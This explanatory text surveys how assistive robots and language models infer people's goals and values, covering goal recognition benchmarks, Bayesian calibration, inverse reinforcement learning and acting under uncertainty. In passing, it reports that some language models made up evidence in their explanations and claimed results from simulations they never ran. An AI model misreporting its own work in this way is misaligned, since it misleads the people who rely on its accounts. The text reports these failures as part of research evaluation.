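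A designer can also reserve some proposals for goals that the usual source rarely or never produces. Picking these uniformly from all 3.5 billion goals would meet the mathematical requirement that every Q(g) be greater than zero, but would have almost no chance of finding the right goal. Drawing them from a grammar of plausible goals is more useful, and a language model could suggest others that nobody wrote rules for. With a fixed number of samples, each reserved proposal replaces one from the usual source, so the robot gets better at noticing unusual goals and slightly worse at recognising ordinary ones.

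## Language models as goal recognisers

Somebody has to describe the domain for a planner and write the rules for a grammar, and the proposal sources described so far have to learn which goals are common. A large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, has already learned a lot about what people tend to want. It might therefore supply both the candidate goals and their probabilities without a hand-built model of Alice's kitchen. It can also express goals in ordinary words, so it can represent finding something to hold the flowers as easily as making coffee.

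*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a system that produces such output. It uses a person's screen, files and notifications to generate statements about that person, each with a confidence. When a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the system assigns a confidence of 1.0 to the statement that the user is invited to a friend's wedding, but only 0.4 to the inference that the user needs to buy or rent a suit. Getting a suit didn't have to be on a predefined list of goals for the system to infer it, but an assistant also needs guesses marked 0.4 to be right about 40% of the time.

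### Choosing from a list of goals

In the 2026 benchmark study that used landmarks as its baseline, Gusmão and colleagues tested the narrower skill of choosing from a given list of goals. They gave four language models the same planning problems as the landmark recogniser, without extra training or worked examples. Each prompt described the available actions, the initial state, the candidate goals and the observed actions. The model had to score every goal between 0 and 1 so that the scores added up to 1, list the goals tied for the highest score, and then explain its answer.

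GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o are commercial models from OpenAI, and GPT-OSS-20B is a smaller OpenAI model that anyone can download. The table shows their results over all four domains, first with 10 per cent of the actions observed and then with all of them:

| Recogniser | Accuracy | Precision | Goals returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47% → 79% | 15% → 66% | 4.6 → 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44% → 45% | 16% → 32% | 4.1 → 1.8 |
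| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% → 97% | 28% → 94% | 4.9 → 1.3 |
| Landmarks | 45% → 99% | 39% → 89% | 1.3 → 1.2 |

Accuracy counts an answer as correct even if the true goal only ties for first place, so it overstates how well a model does when it returns many goals. A model that gave all its candidates the same score would be 100 per cent accurate. Precision corrects for this by dividing the credit for a correct answer by the number of goals returned. It is the chance that a robot would help with the right goal if it picked one of the returned goals at random. With a tenth of the actions observed, GPT-OSS-20B was much more accurate than the landmark recogniser but less precise, so the robot would help with the right goal more often if it used the landmark recogniser.

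When the share of actions observed rose from 10 to 30 per cent, GPT-5.4's accuracy unexpectedly fell from 47 to 37 per cent. A change in precision helps to explain the drop, as the model returned 2.0 goals instead of 4.6 and its precision rose from 15 to 22 per cent. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 32 per cent over the same range and recovered to only 45 per cent with the full plan.

Some results were no better than guessing. The problems about moving containers had about seven candidate goals, so picking at random would give a precision of about 14 per cent. GPT-4o's precision was 13 per cent even with the full plan, and GPT-5.4's was 9 per cent with a tenth of it. The fourth model, Alibaba's small Qwen 3.5-9B, often returned no answer, and its average accuracy over the four domains never exceeded 25 per cent.

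Gusmão and colleagues conclude that the models have enough knowledge of these domains, but that some cannot combine a growing sequence of actions into a prediction. GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller model, may also have outperformed GPT-5.4 partly because it reasoned more before giving its scores. It produced between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem, while GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200. A list of 14 scored goals with an explanation takes up much of 1,200 tokens, so GPT-5.4 probably did little reasoning first. GPT-OSS-20B took about two minutes per problem on the researchers' own computer, which is too slow for a robot that has to keep up with someone making breakfast.

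The benchmark also does little to test knowledge of what people usually want. In the block problems, the goals are stacks that spell words such as *cash* and *raw*, and this knowledge does not help much in choosing between them. Kitchen problems would be a better test of it, and it is supposed to be a language model's main advantage.

### Errors in the explanations

The explanations for the block problems contained several kinds of error, including made-up evidence. In one problem, GPT-4o wrote that no candidate goal included a particular block, when several did. In another, it justified its choice by citing two blocks that did not appear in the observed actions.

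The models were also overconfident early on. With 30 per cent of the actions observed, GPT-5.4 correctly narrowed one problem to four goals, including the true one, but then settled on a single wrong goal. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes treated a half-built stack as the finished one. The prompt may have contributed, because it did not mention that actions could be missing from the sequence.

All four models gave less weight to goals in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o tended to favour the first. If the same happened in a home, the robot's estimate of what Alice wants for breakfast would depend partly on whether coffee came first or tenth on its list.

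These explanations are weak evidence about how the models arrived at their scores, since the models wrote them afterwards. A sensible explanation also doesn't guarantee a sensible probability. In one case, GPT-4o identified facts that distinguished the goals but gave every goal the same score.

### Updating beliefs as evidence arrives

Developers have released newer models since this study. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) later examined how well language models combine evidence by comparing their beliefs with those that Bayes' rule requires. In one test, the model had to work out which of eight invented proteins it was examining. The prompt gave it the prior and all the information it needed to calculate the likelihoods.

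Without reasoning, the newer models often ranked the right protein first but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, their posteriors were almost exact. In a harder version with no simple formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly, and models sometimes reported the results of simulations they had not run. Once Gemini could run code, it wrote and ran a simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

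Poor arithmetic is therefore no longer a decisive objection to language models as goal recognisers. But in a home, the model has to estimate the likelihoods itself, such as the probability that somebody who wants coffee will open the refrigerator first, and correct arithmetic cannot make up for bad estimates.

A second test was closer to the assistant's problem. The models played 20 Questions with any animal as a possible answer, adding and removing candidates during the game. With reasoning, one model's beliefs stayed mostly consistent with Bayes' rule for up to ten questions. Filbry and colleagues had no independent figures for how likely a "yes" was for each animal and question, so they used the model's own estimates as the standard. A model whose estimates wrongly imply that penguins can't swim could therefore pass this test while ruling out the right animal.

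Consistency also depended on asking related questions in the same conversation. When the researchers asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, most of the models' answers broke basic rules of probability, for example by giving probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes that could not both happen. Within a single conversation, the two newer models rarely did this. An assistant that talks to Alice every day would therefore need to keep a written record of its beliefs, as Filbry and colleagues recommend.

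A model can also infer something about a person without using it well. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, gave seven older and smaller models 50 film ratings from a simulated user. The models had to infer which of four types of viewer the user was and predict the rating of another film. The researchers measured how much of its probability each model would have to move to match the Bayesian answer:

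| Model | Type of viewer | Next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 61% | 28% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 45% | 53% |

Some of this gap is unavoidable, because the models were given only each type's average ratings, while the Bayesian calculation used the full distributions. But the larger model was better at recognising the viewer's type but worse at predicting the rating. A robot with the same weakness might get better at recognising that Alice is in a hurry but worse at predicting what she will do next.

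Conversation brings further problems. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) reports that a model's stated confidence greatly exceeded its accuracy at the second turn. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) describes models that acknowledge a clarification but still give an answer shaped by the interpretation that the clarification should have ruled out. For example, if Alice says the mug is for flowers, the robot might agree but still start grinding coffee beans.

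### Proposing goals during a conversation

A person's goals also change as they talk. Someone may ask for cake ingredients, then decide on a vanilla cake for 12, then add that it must be dairy-free. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, call this an *open-universe assistance game*. An ordinary assistance game has a fixed θ from a known set of possibilities. The open-universe version replaces θ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change, and the reward is the number of current goals the assistant has satisfied.

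Exact inference in such a game is intractable, so their system, GOOD (GOals from Open-ended Dialogue), uses language models to approximate it. After each round of conversation, GOOD proposes new sets of goals, removes those that no longer seem likely or relevant, and ranks the rest. The assistant then acts on the likely goals or asks another question.

One version of GOOD calculates a number for each set of goals. A language model compares pairs of sets and judges which is more likely given the conversation. The winner gets two points in its win score *w*, the loser gets two points in its loss score *l*, and a tie adds to both sets' wins or both sets' losses. GOOD then estimates each set's win rate as

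(w + 1) / (w + l + 2).

The assistant may act on a set if this figure is at least 0.85 and its variance is at most 0.02.

A goal's win rate differs from the probability that the person has that goal, because the win rate depends on how weak the alternatives were. Suppose vanilla cake and lemon cake each beat three silly alternatives. Each has six winning points and no losing points, so each gets a win rate of 7/8, or 0.875, with a variance of about 0.012. Both pass the test, and their win rates add up to 1.75. If the person wants only one cake, the probabilities of the two goals cannot add up to more than one.

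Ma and colleagues tested ranking methods on 30 multiple-choice questions, treating the answers as goals. When the model was given a list with four wordings of each of the five answers, pairwise comparison always ranked the right answer first. Asking the model for the best answer, or for a probability distribution over all the answers, gave the right answer 56 to 63 per cent of the time. When the model had to generate the list itself, pairwise comparison was right 33 per cent of the time, about the same as the other methods. Ranking was therefore not the main obstacle in the second test, because no ranking method can choose an answer that isn't on the list.

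They also tested the whole system on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and programming. Language models played users described in written profiles, such as a busy marketing manager with a nut allergy who loves lemon drizzle cake, and other language models judged the results. In each domain, at least one configuration of GOOD did as well as or better than assistants that kept only the conversation or a summary of it. This comparison favours GOOD, because it had several configurations and each of the other assistants had only one. In a small check, human raters mostly ranked the methods in the same order as the language-model judges.

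*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version that followed Bayes' rule more closely. It prompted a language model to role-play a person with a given goal and measured how probable the user's words were in that role. Suppose the words "I'd like something sweet" have a probability of 0.002 from someone who wants cocoa and 0.0001 from someone who wants noodles. With equal priors, cocoa gets a posterior of 0.95. The system also included a role with no stated goal. If that role explained the user's words best, the system looked for new goals to add.

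This gives a real likelihood, but only of a language model playing the part saying those words. On a multiple-choice test like the one above, the method was right 94 per cent of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model and 88 per cent with a 70-billion-parameter model. In the full shopping and robot tasks, human raters did not rate it significantly better than a version that did not track goals.

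Other researchers have applied the same idea to actions. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a language model predicts what a person would do under each candidate goal, and the system compares the predictions with what the person did. This is inverse planning with a language model in place of the planner.

### Training a model to explain behaviour

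Making these comparisons after every action is slow. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a small language model to give the result in a single step. Nobody has to label the training examples with the person's true goal. The model observes some actions and outputs several goals Gᵢ with probabilities qᵢ. A planner or a larger language model then estimates how well each goal explains the actions, and the small model receives the reward

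R = Σ qᵢ · log(P(O | Gᵢ) · P(Gᵢ)) − Σ qᵢ · log qᵢ.

The first sum rewards giving high probability to goals that are plausible and explain the actions well. The second part, the *entropy* term, rewards spreading the probability out. For any fixed list of different goals, the total reward is highest when the probabilities match Bayes' rule. Suppose the prior times the likelihood is 0.3 for coffee and 0.1 for juice. Bayes' rule gives posteriors of 0.75 and 0.25, for which the reward is about −0.92. The reward falls to −1.06 if each goal gets 0.5, and to −1.20 if coffee gets all the probability. Without the entropy term, the reward would be highest with all the probability on coffee.

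Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on a grid where a person wants to put two coloured objects next to each other. On questions with two possible answers, training raised one small model's accuracy from 38 to 95 per cent. The trained model then helped a simulated person finish 23 per cent faster, while GPT-5.2 gave no speed-up because its predictions kept changing and its helper kept changing direction. The comparison was not quite fair, because only the trained model's prompt included the rule that the person always goes to the nearer object first.

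They also used a simulated home with tasks such as setting a table and loading a dishwasher. A larger language model supplied both the likelihoods and the priors for training. The speed-ups were:

| Model | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-4B after MindZero training | 19.1% |
| The same, with only one goal at a time | 10.3% |
| The same, without the entropy term | 5.2% |
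| Gemini 3 Flash, without MindZero training | 17.7% |

Tracking several possible goals at once clearly made the assistant more useful. The prior mattered less, since the speed-up was still 17.0 per cent without it, but it prevented the model from getting a high likelihood by putting every object in the home into the goal, which would make almost any action a step towards it.

Twelve students then did four of the household tasks themselves. On average, the trained model made them 19.7 per cent faster, Gemini 3 Flash 23.4 per cent and the untrained model 2.6 per cent. The difference between the trained model and Gemini 3 Flash was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real difference.

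MindZero uses a language model, but its household goals have a fixed vocabulary. The prompt allows five kinds of task, 11 kinds of object and five destinations. The goal space is still combinatorial, because the objects and their numbers can vary, but someone had to define its parts.

### Whether the probabilities are calibrated

GOOD, MindZero and the recognition study measure accuracy, quality of help or speed, but none reports whether its probabilities were calibrated. In principle, MindZero comes closest to calibration because its reward favours correct posteriors, but those posteriors can only be as good as the likelihoods and priors used in training. In the home setting, another language model supplied both, and the tests did not check them against how often people pursue each goal.

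An open vocabulary also makes it harder to say what a probability refers to. Suppose a robot's list contains "make coffee", "brew a cup of coffee", "have some coffee" and "drink juice", and it gives each one 0.25. Coffee then has a probability of 0.75 only because it appears under three names. MindZero's formula has the same weakness unless the system merges duplicates. In the example with coffee and juice, listing coffee twice instead of juice raises the highest possible reward from −0.92 to −0.51. Duplicates are easy to spot in a fixed format but much harder in free text. Goals can also overlap, since somebody who wants coffee also wants a hot drink, and then their probabilities should not add up to one.

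*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) deals with this by sorting a model's complete answers into a fixed number of meanings, with a category for answers that match none of them. It then adjusts the probabilities to fit a separately specified posterior. In controlled tests with two models, the method recovered the right posteriors on new cases, although the order of the evidence still affected the results. The models' uncertainty about their wording was not by itself a good measure of uncertainty about the answer.

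Somebody must decide in advance which meanings the method should distinguish, which brings back part of the fixed list that language models were supposed to remove. The method also needs a correct posterior as its target, which isn't available in a home. An assistant could instead record its predictions and later ask people what they had wanted. That would work for coffee, which Alice makes most mornings, but it would provide very little data on a goal she has once a year.

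## From recognised goals to a person's values

Alice and her housemate Ben both want coffee at six in the morning. Alice opens a tin of ground coffee because the grinder would wake the baby next door. Ben grinds beans because he can't stand tinned coffee and thinks neighbours should put up with a minute of noise. A perfect goal recogniser would return the same goal for both, so a robot given only that goal could easily make coffee in a way that one of them would object to.

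The goal leaves out much of what the robot needs to know. It does not include Alice's priorities, such as whether she would rather have the last of the milk in her coffee or on her cereal, or which means she accepts. It also leaves out side effects, such as waking the baby, because it lists only the facts that must be true at the end, and the baby being asleep is not among them. Finally, it does not show whether her concern is stable. She may have cared about the neighbours' sleep for years or just have a headache today.

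A reward function can cover priorities, means and side effects, for example by adding points for coffee and subtracting them for noise. The question is how much of the reward function a robot can work out by watching a person.

### Learning how often a person has each goal

The simplest addition to a recognised goal is a record of how often the person has had it before. *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition* builds such a record from repeated episodes. For each past episode, the method runs a landmark recogniser with equal priors. If the true goal is among those that the recogniser ranks highest, the method adds one to the count C(G) of every goal in that top group. The prior is then

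P(G) = (k + C(G)) / (k · |𝒢| + Σ C(G′)),

where |𝒢| is the number of candidate goals. The constant k, which was 1 in the experiments, stops a goal from getting a prior of zero just because the person hasn't had it yet.

Suppose that after 20 mornings the counts are 12 for coffee with cereal, 5 for coffee with a bagel, 3 for juice with a bagel and 0 for juice with cereal. The priors are 13/24, 6/24, 4/24 and 1/24, or about 0.54, 0.25, 0.17 and 0.04.

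The experiments used simulated agents with two patterns of preference. One agent always had the same goal. The other had a favourite goal half the time and otherwise tended to choose similar ones. With a tenth of the actions observed, the true goal ranked first or tied for first in these shares of problems:

| Domain | Equal priors | Learned prior, varied goals | Learned prior, one goal |
|---|---|---|---|
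| Stacking blocks | 22% | 44% | 68% |
| Moving through a grid | 71% | 73% | 99% |
| Detecting intrusions | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Delivering packages | 62% | 80% | 100% |

The prior helped most when there was little other evidence. But in the block problems, once the recogniser had seen every action, the prior learned from varied goals lowered accuracy to 66 per cent, from 100 per cent with equal priors.

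The likelihood is probably the cause. It is the share of a goal's landmarks that the observer has seen, so it stays high for goals that the actions have practically ruled out. If Alice makes juice and cereal for once, that goal gets a likelihood of 1, but coffee with cereal may still get 0.5 because half of its landmarks concern the cereal. Multiplying these likelihoods by the priors above makes coffee with cereal 6.5 times as probable as the breakfast she has just made.

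The method also requires the true goal of each past episode, so an assistant would have to ask or wait to see how each morning ended. It could then count the true goals directly. Counting only the episodes that the recogniser got right makes hard-to-recognise goals look rarer than they are.

Even a perfect count would measure how often Alice has a goal, not how much it matters to her. She makes coffee every day and phones her mother once a week, but she might skip the coffee to make the call. The count also omits means and side effects, so if Alice and Ben want coffee equally often, they get the same prior for it. And it gives a morning from last year the same weight as yesterday, so it adjusts slowly when someone changes.

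### Why behaviour does not fix a reward function

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) resembles inverse planning, but it tries to recover a person's whole reward function instead of their goal. It takes the person's *policy*, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and looks for a reward function that would lead to it. Several reward functions usually fit the same policy, because people can do the same thing for different reasons (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

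Here are two reward functions that Alice might have. Opening the tin scores 0 under both.

| | Fresher taste | Noise next door | Effort of grinding | Total for grinding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She cares about the baby | +2 | −5 | 0 | −3 |
| She dislikes grinding | +2 | 0 | −5 | −3 |

Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, both explanations predict that she will open the tin 95 per cent of the time, so watching her for a hundred more mornings would not show which is right. The difference matters when the robot offers to grind the beans. If she cares about the baby, grinding still scores −3, because the grinder is just as loud when a robot uses it, but if she dislikes the effort, grinding now scores +2.

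Other differences between reward functions are harmless. Suppose a reward function adds 3 points when a mug leaves the cupboard and subtracts 3 when it goes back. Ignoring discounting, these points cancel out by the end of every breakfast. Researchers call this *potential shaping*, and its general form is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ gives a number to each state and γ is the discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only in three ways: by potential shaping, by a positive scale factor, or by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its average.

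Adding a convention can narrow the remaining reward functions to one. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the example of fixing the reward of a reference action in each state, such as zero for an outside option. This gives a unique answer, but it doesn't help in the coffee example, where opening the tin already scores zero and the robot still can't tell consideration from laziness.

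Seeing the person in different circumstances helps more. If the neighbours go on holiday and Alice starts grinding beans, she probably cares about the baby. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier proofs that demonstrations in just two environments can be enough if actions have sufficiently different effects in each. The paper's own method chooses the environment where another demonstration would be most informative. In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that chose this way from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. It often picked mazes with no route to any goal, where the simulated expert wanders at random, showing that it has no preference among the squares that aren't goals.

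The method assumes that the expert is noisily optimal, with a known level of noise, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Villin and colleagues tested it only in small simulated environments. They also prove that part of the error shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, while another part comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveals. For example, observing more mornings in the same kitchen won't reduce this second part if the neighbours are always home.

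All of this takes for granted that people tend to choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show what happens without that assumption. They describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward function and a decision rule that turns rewards into actions. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer may choose the decision rule freely. Alice's tin-opening fits all of these pairs:

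- she prefers the tin and picks the action with the highest reward;
- she prefers anything but the tin and picks the action with the lowest reward;
- she has no preferences and opens tins regardless.

Observing Alice in different environments can't settle this, because each pair can predict the same actions in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Reversing both the reward and the decision rule takes only a few extra symbols, so an explanation in which Alice always gets the opposite of what she wants is about as simple as the sensible one. An observer therefore needs what they call normative assumptions, which observation alone can't supply. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and designers can build them into a robot, but how well it infers values will then depend on how good the assumptions are.

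### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Every behaviour model is wrong to some extent, so it matters how much damage a small error does. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging result and one encouraging result about this.

An arbitrarily small error in the behaviour model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose Alice sets the strength of her coffee on a continuous dial from 0 to 1, and the robot sees her choose 1. It assumes Boltzmann rationality and concludes that she likes strong coffee. In fact she likes weak coffee, but has a quirk that makes her greatly overvalue a very narrow range of settings at the top of the dial. The range is so narrow that her overall behaviour almost matches what the robot's model predicts for someone who likes weak coffee, but the robot's only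 observation happens to fall inside that range.

The proof builds this kind of quirk around every action in the dataset. It requires continuous actions but works for any dataset and any assumed model, even when every observed action is the most probable one for the real person. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because the person's quirks would have to line up exactly with what the robot happened to observe.

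Their encouraging result rules out such spikes by assuming that both the real policy and the model are *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters θ. Roughly, this means that if a stronger dislike of noise makes Alice less likely to grind beans, an even stronger dislike can't make her more likely to do it again. They also assume that a single reward function fits the data best. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most

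(2 / c) · D,

where c measures how strongly log-concave the policies are, and D is the average divergence between the model's action probabilities and the person's. Halving D halves the bound. The assumption can fail even in simple settings, and Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a grid of nine squares.

Their experiments are consistent with the encouraging result. In three small grid worlds, the simulated person either underestimated the risk of slipping or gave too little weight to future rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the simulated pilot either misjudged how the craft accelerates or was still learning to fly. In every case, smaller errors in the behaviour model were associated with smaller errors in the inferred reward.

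The researchers then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these players and mixed it in varying proportions with a near-optimal one. The closer the mixture was to the human policy, the more accurately the researchers could use it to infer where the landing pad was. These results are consistent, but each experiment had only one unknown number to infer, such as the pad's position. The researchers also improved the models by moving them straight towards the right answer, which is impossible without already knowing how someone behaves.

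Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper asks for a guarantee that holds for every possible reward function. Let f be the behaviour model that the robot assumes and g the true one. Each takes a reward function and returns a policy. The robot sees the policy g(R₂) of someone whose true reward is R₂, and infers some R₁ for which f(R₁) = g(R₂). The model f is *robust to misspecification with g* if these conditions hold:

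- whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent;
- whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), they are also equivalent, so the method works when the model is right;
- f can produce every policy that g can produce;
- f and g are different.

"Equivalent" can mean that two reward functions have the same optimal policies, or that they rank all policies in the same order. An assistant often needs the full ranking because the best option may be unavailable. For example, if the tin is empty, the robot has to know whether Alice would rather have tea or wake the baby.

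If the robot needs only the optimal policies, the Boltzmann-rational model is fairly robust, because it works for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. If the robot needs the full ranking, the model still works if the value of β is wrong, but not if anything else is. Skalse and Abate show that a model of perfectly optimal behaviour is not robust to any error by either standard. None of the standard models can guarantee an equivalent reward if the robot is wrong about how much the person discounts the future or about what the person's actions do.

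This definition treats a tiny error in the reward like a huge one. Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore replace equivalence with a distance in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, and ask whether the inferred reward always stays within a given distance of the true one. They conclude that very mild misspecification can still cause very large errors. They also object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, because rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for noise are numerically close even though the first describes someone who likes noise and the second someone who dislikes it.

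The two groups' theorems are compatible because Hong and colleagues bound an average error for policies that change smoothly with the reward, while Skalse and Abate consider the worst case over all reward functions. Better behaviour models are therefore worth having, but a model that predicts Alice's actions well could still lead an assistant to badly wrong conclusions about what she values.

Some errors come from what the robot can't observe. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that missing records can make sensible decisions look like mistakes. If Alice can hear the baby through the wall and the robot can't, her choice of coffee will look erratic. Their method looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the person's actions appear optimal. The robot could use this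 to recognise that it may have missed something, but not to identify what it missed.

### Learning how someone really pursues each goal

In *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026), a recogniser learns from examples how a person goes about each goal, instead of assuming a decision rule. In the paper's example, someone can walk to a grocery store by two equally quick routes, north then east or east then north, and always goes north first to pass through a park. One day the person sets off east. A recogniser that assumes optimal behaviour can't tell whether the destination is the store or the person's workplace to the south-east, but one that has learned the habit infers the workplace.

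GRAIL trains a separate policy πg for each candidate goal g on recordings of someone pursuing that goal. When it sees new behaviour, it compares each observed action aₜ with the one that the policy would take in the same state sₜ:

score(g) = −(1/T) Σ ‖πg(sₜ) − aₜ‖²,

where T is the number of observed actions. The goal with the highest score wins. The comparison needs no planner, so it is fast.

Elhadad and colleagues tried three ways of training the policies. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the recorded action in each state. GAIL trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the recordings. AIRL is similar but also learns a reward function. They compared all three with GRAQL, the earlier method that learns to reach each goal by trial and error.

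With two goals and an artificial habit like the one in the park example, all three versions had a perfect F₁-score of 1, while GRAQL scored between 0.3 and 0.5. The F₁-score ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a recogniser picks wrong goals or misses right ones. The same rule generated the training and test recordings, so the result shows that GRAIL can learn a consistent habit but doesn't show whether people's habits are consistent enough to learn.

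In other tests on the same small grid, agents either took shortest paths or wasted effort by turning around before each action:

| Behaviour, number of goals, share observed | GRAQL | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasteful, 6 goals, 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Wasteful, 6 goals, 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Shortest paths, 4 goals, 10% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
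| Shortest paths, 6 goals, 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Training time per goal | 300 s | 5 s | 60 s | 240 s |

GRAIL's advantage is clearest when agents behave wastefully. But when agents took the shortest path to one of two or four possible goals, GRAQL had the highest score in nearly every test. Each score is an average of ten runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.28, so the smaller differences mean little.

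Training time grows in proportion to the number of goals. At five seconds per goal, training for all 1,080 menus in the Kitchen domain would take 90 minutes. The number of recordings needed is a tighter limit. GRAIL trained on seven recordings per goal in the grid, and at that rate Alice would have to cook 7,560 meals before the robot could recognise every menu.

GRAIL captures some of the difference between Alice and Ben, because it would learn that she opens tins and he grinds beans, but it would not learn why. If Alice often opens the wrong cupboard when she looks for mugs, GRAIL will learn that mistake just as it learns her choice of coffee, and a robot that treated all her habits as preferences might start keeping the mugs in that cupboard. GRAIL's scores also aren't probabilities, and Elhadad and colleagues leave calibrated probabilities to future work.

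### What each kind of value takes to infer

A robot could infer Alice's priorities from occasions when she can't have everything, such as a morning with only enough milk for coffee or cereal. It would learn more from one such choice than from a month of mornings with plenty of milk. To compare goals that never compete directly, it needs to put them all on one scale. Tracking arbitrary utility functions is intractable, so the scale has to be simpler, such as a weighted sum of a few features.

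An assistant could infer which methods a person accepts by observing how she pursues the same goal on several occasions, provided that she had alternatives. For example, if her coffee grinder is broken, opening a tin of coffee is not evidence of her taste in coffee.

Side effects are harder, because the robot needs to see Alice choose both when the side effect is present and when it is absent, with everything else much the same. The robot's reward function must also be able to include noise as a feature. Even then, people avoid serious harm so reliably that their behaviour doesn't show how bad they think it is. If Alice never grinds beans while the baby is asleep, the robot can tell that the noise outweighs the better taste, but not whether it subtracts 3 points or 300 from her reward. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which estimates how much simulated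 agents care about one another, reports that inference is difficult when behaviour is either very random or fully deterministic. With almost no prior information about rewards, its estimates of each agent's own rewards were no better than random guesses.

Checking whether a value is stable requires dated records over months and a model that allows people to change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods assume a fixed policy, even when they account for human error. If Alice starts grinding beans in March, she may have stopped caring about the noise, the neighbours may have moved out, or she may have just learned to use the grinder. Only the first would be a change in her values, and the robot can't recognise it without knowing whether the neighbours have moved and whether she already knew how to use the grinder.

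## Helping while the goal is still uncertain

The robot may never find out why Alice started grinding beans in March, but it still has to decide what to do when she walks into the kitchen. It can often choose a good action without knowing her goal.

### Actions that suit several goals

Suppose the robot has time for one job before Alice arrives. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to her wanting cereal and 0.4 to her wanting a bagel. Preparing the right breakfast saves her 40 seconds, and preparing the wrong one delays her by 30. The robot could instead put both the milk and the cream cheese on the counter, which saves her 15 seconds whichever she wants.

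| Action | Seconds saved if cereal | Seconds saved if bagel | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour cereal and milk | 40 | −30 | 12 |
| Toast a bagel | −30 | 40 | −2 |
| Put out milk and cream cheese | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Acting on the most probable goal saves 12 seconds on average, while the action that suits both goals saves 15. Pouring the cereal becomes the best choice only when the probability that Alice wants cereal passes about 0.64. If a mistake delayed Alice by five minutes instead of 30 seconds, that threshold would rise to about 0.93, so no single threshold suits every decision. An overconfident recogniser that assigned a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.6 would make the robot pour the cereal too early.

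Many assistants wait to help until they are confident of one goal. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, studied robot arms that a person steers with a joystick while the robot adds its own movements. In one task, the person moved a fork towards one of three bites of food. An assistant that predicted the goal before helping gave help only 31 per cent of the time, and took an average of 29.4 seconds to reach its confidence threshold.

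Their alternative chooses the robot action *a* with the lowest expected remaining cost:

Σ P(g) · Q_g(x, u, a).

Here x is the position of the arm, u is the person's joystick input, and Q_g is the cost of taking action *a* and then finishing the task if the goal is g. The sum runs over all candidate goals. If all three bites are on the same side of the plate, the robot can start moving towards them immediately. Participants said this early help was the most useful, because getting the fork into position took the most time.

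In a test with 23 people, participants got their chosen bite more often and faster with this method than with the one that predicted first, and they preferred it. In a simpler grasping task with ten people, it was again faster and needed less joystick movement. But participants felt less in control, and one said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own", so time saved is not a complete measure of how much the method helps.

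When a robot expects to learn the goal later, it can also try to keep its options open. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an agent that will learn the true reward function only after a delay. Until then, the agent balances expected reward against its ability to pursue a range of possible rewards. For example, if there is only enough milk for coffee or cereal, the robot should avoid using it before learning which one Alice wants.

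*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to increase how much a person's actions influence what happens, without inferring the person's goal. The method beat earlier methods of this kind on artificial tasks and worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. It avoids the problem of a large goal space, but it doesn't use evidence about what the person wants. A robot might clear the counter to give Alice more options, even when everything she has done suggests that she wants coffee.

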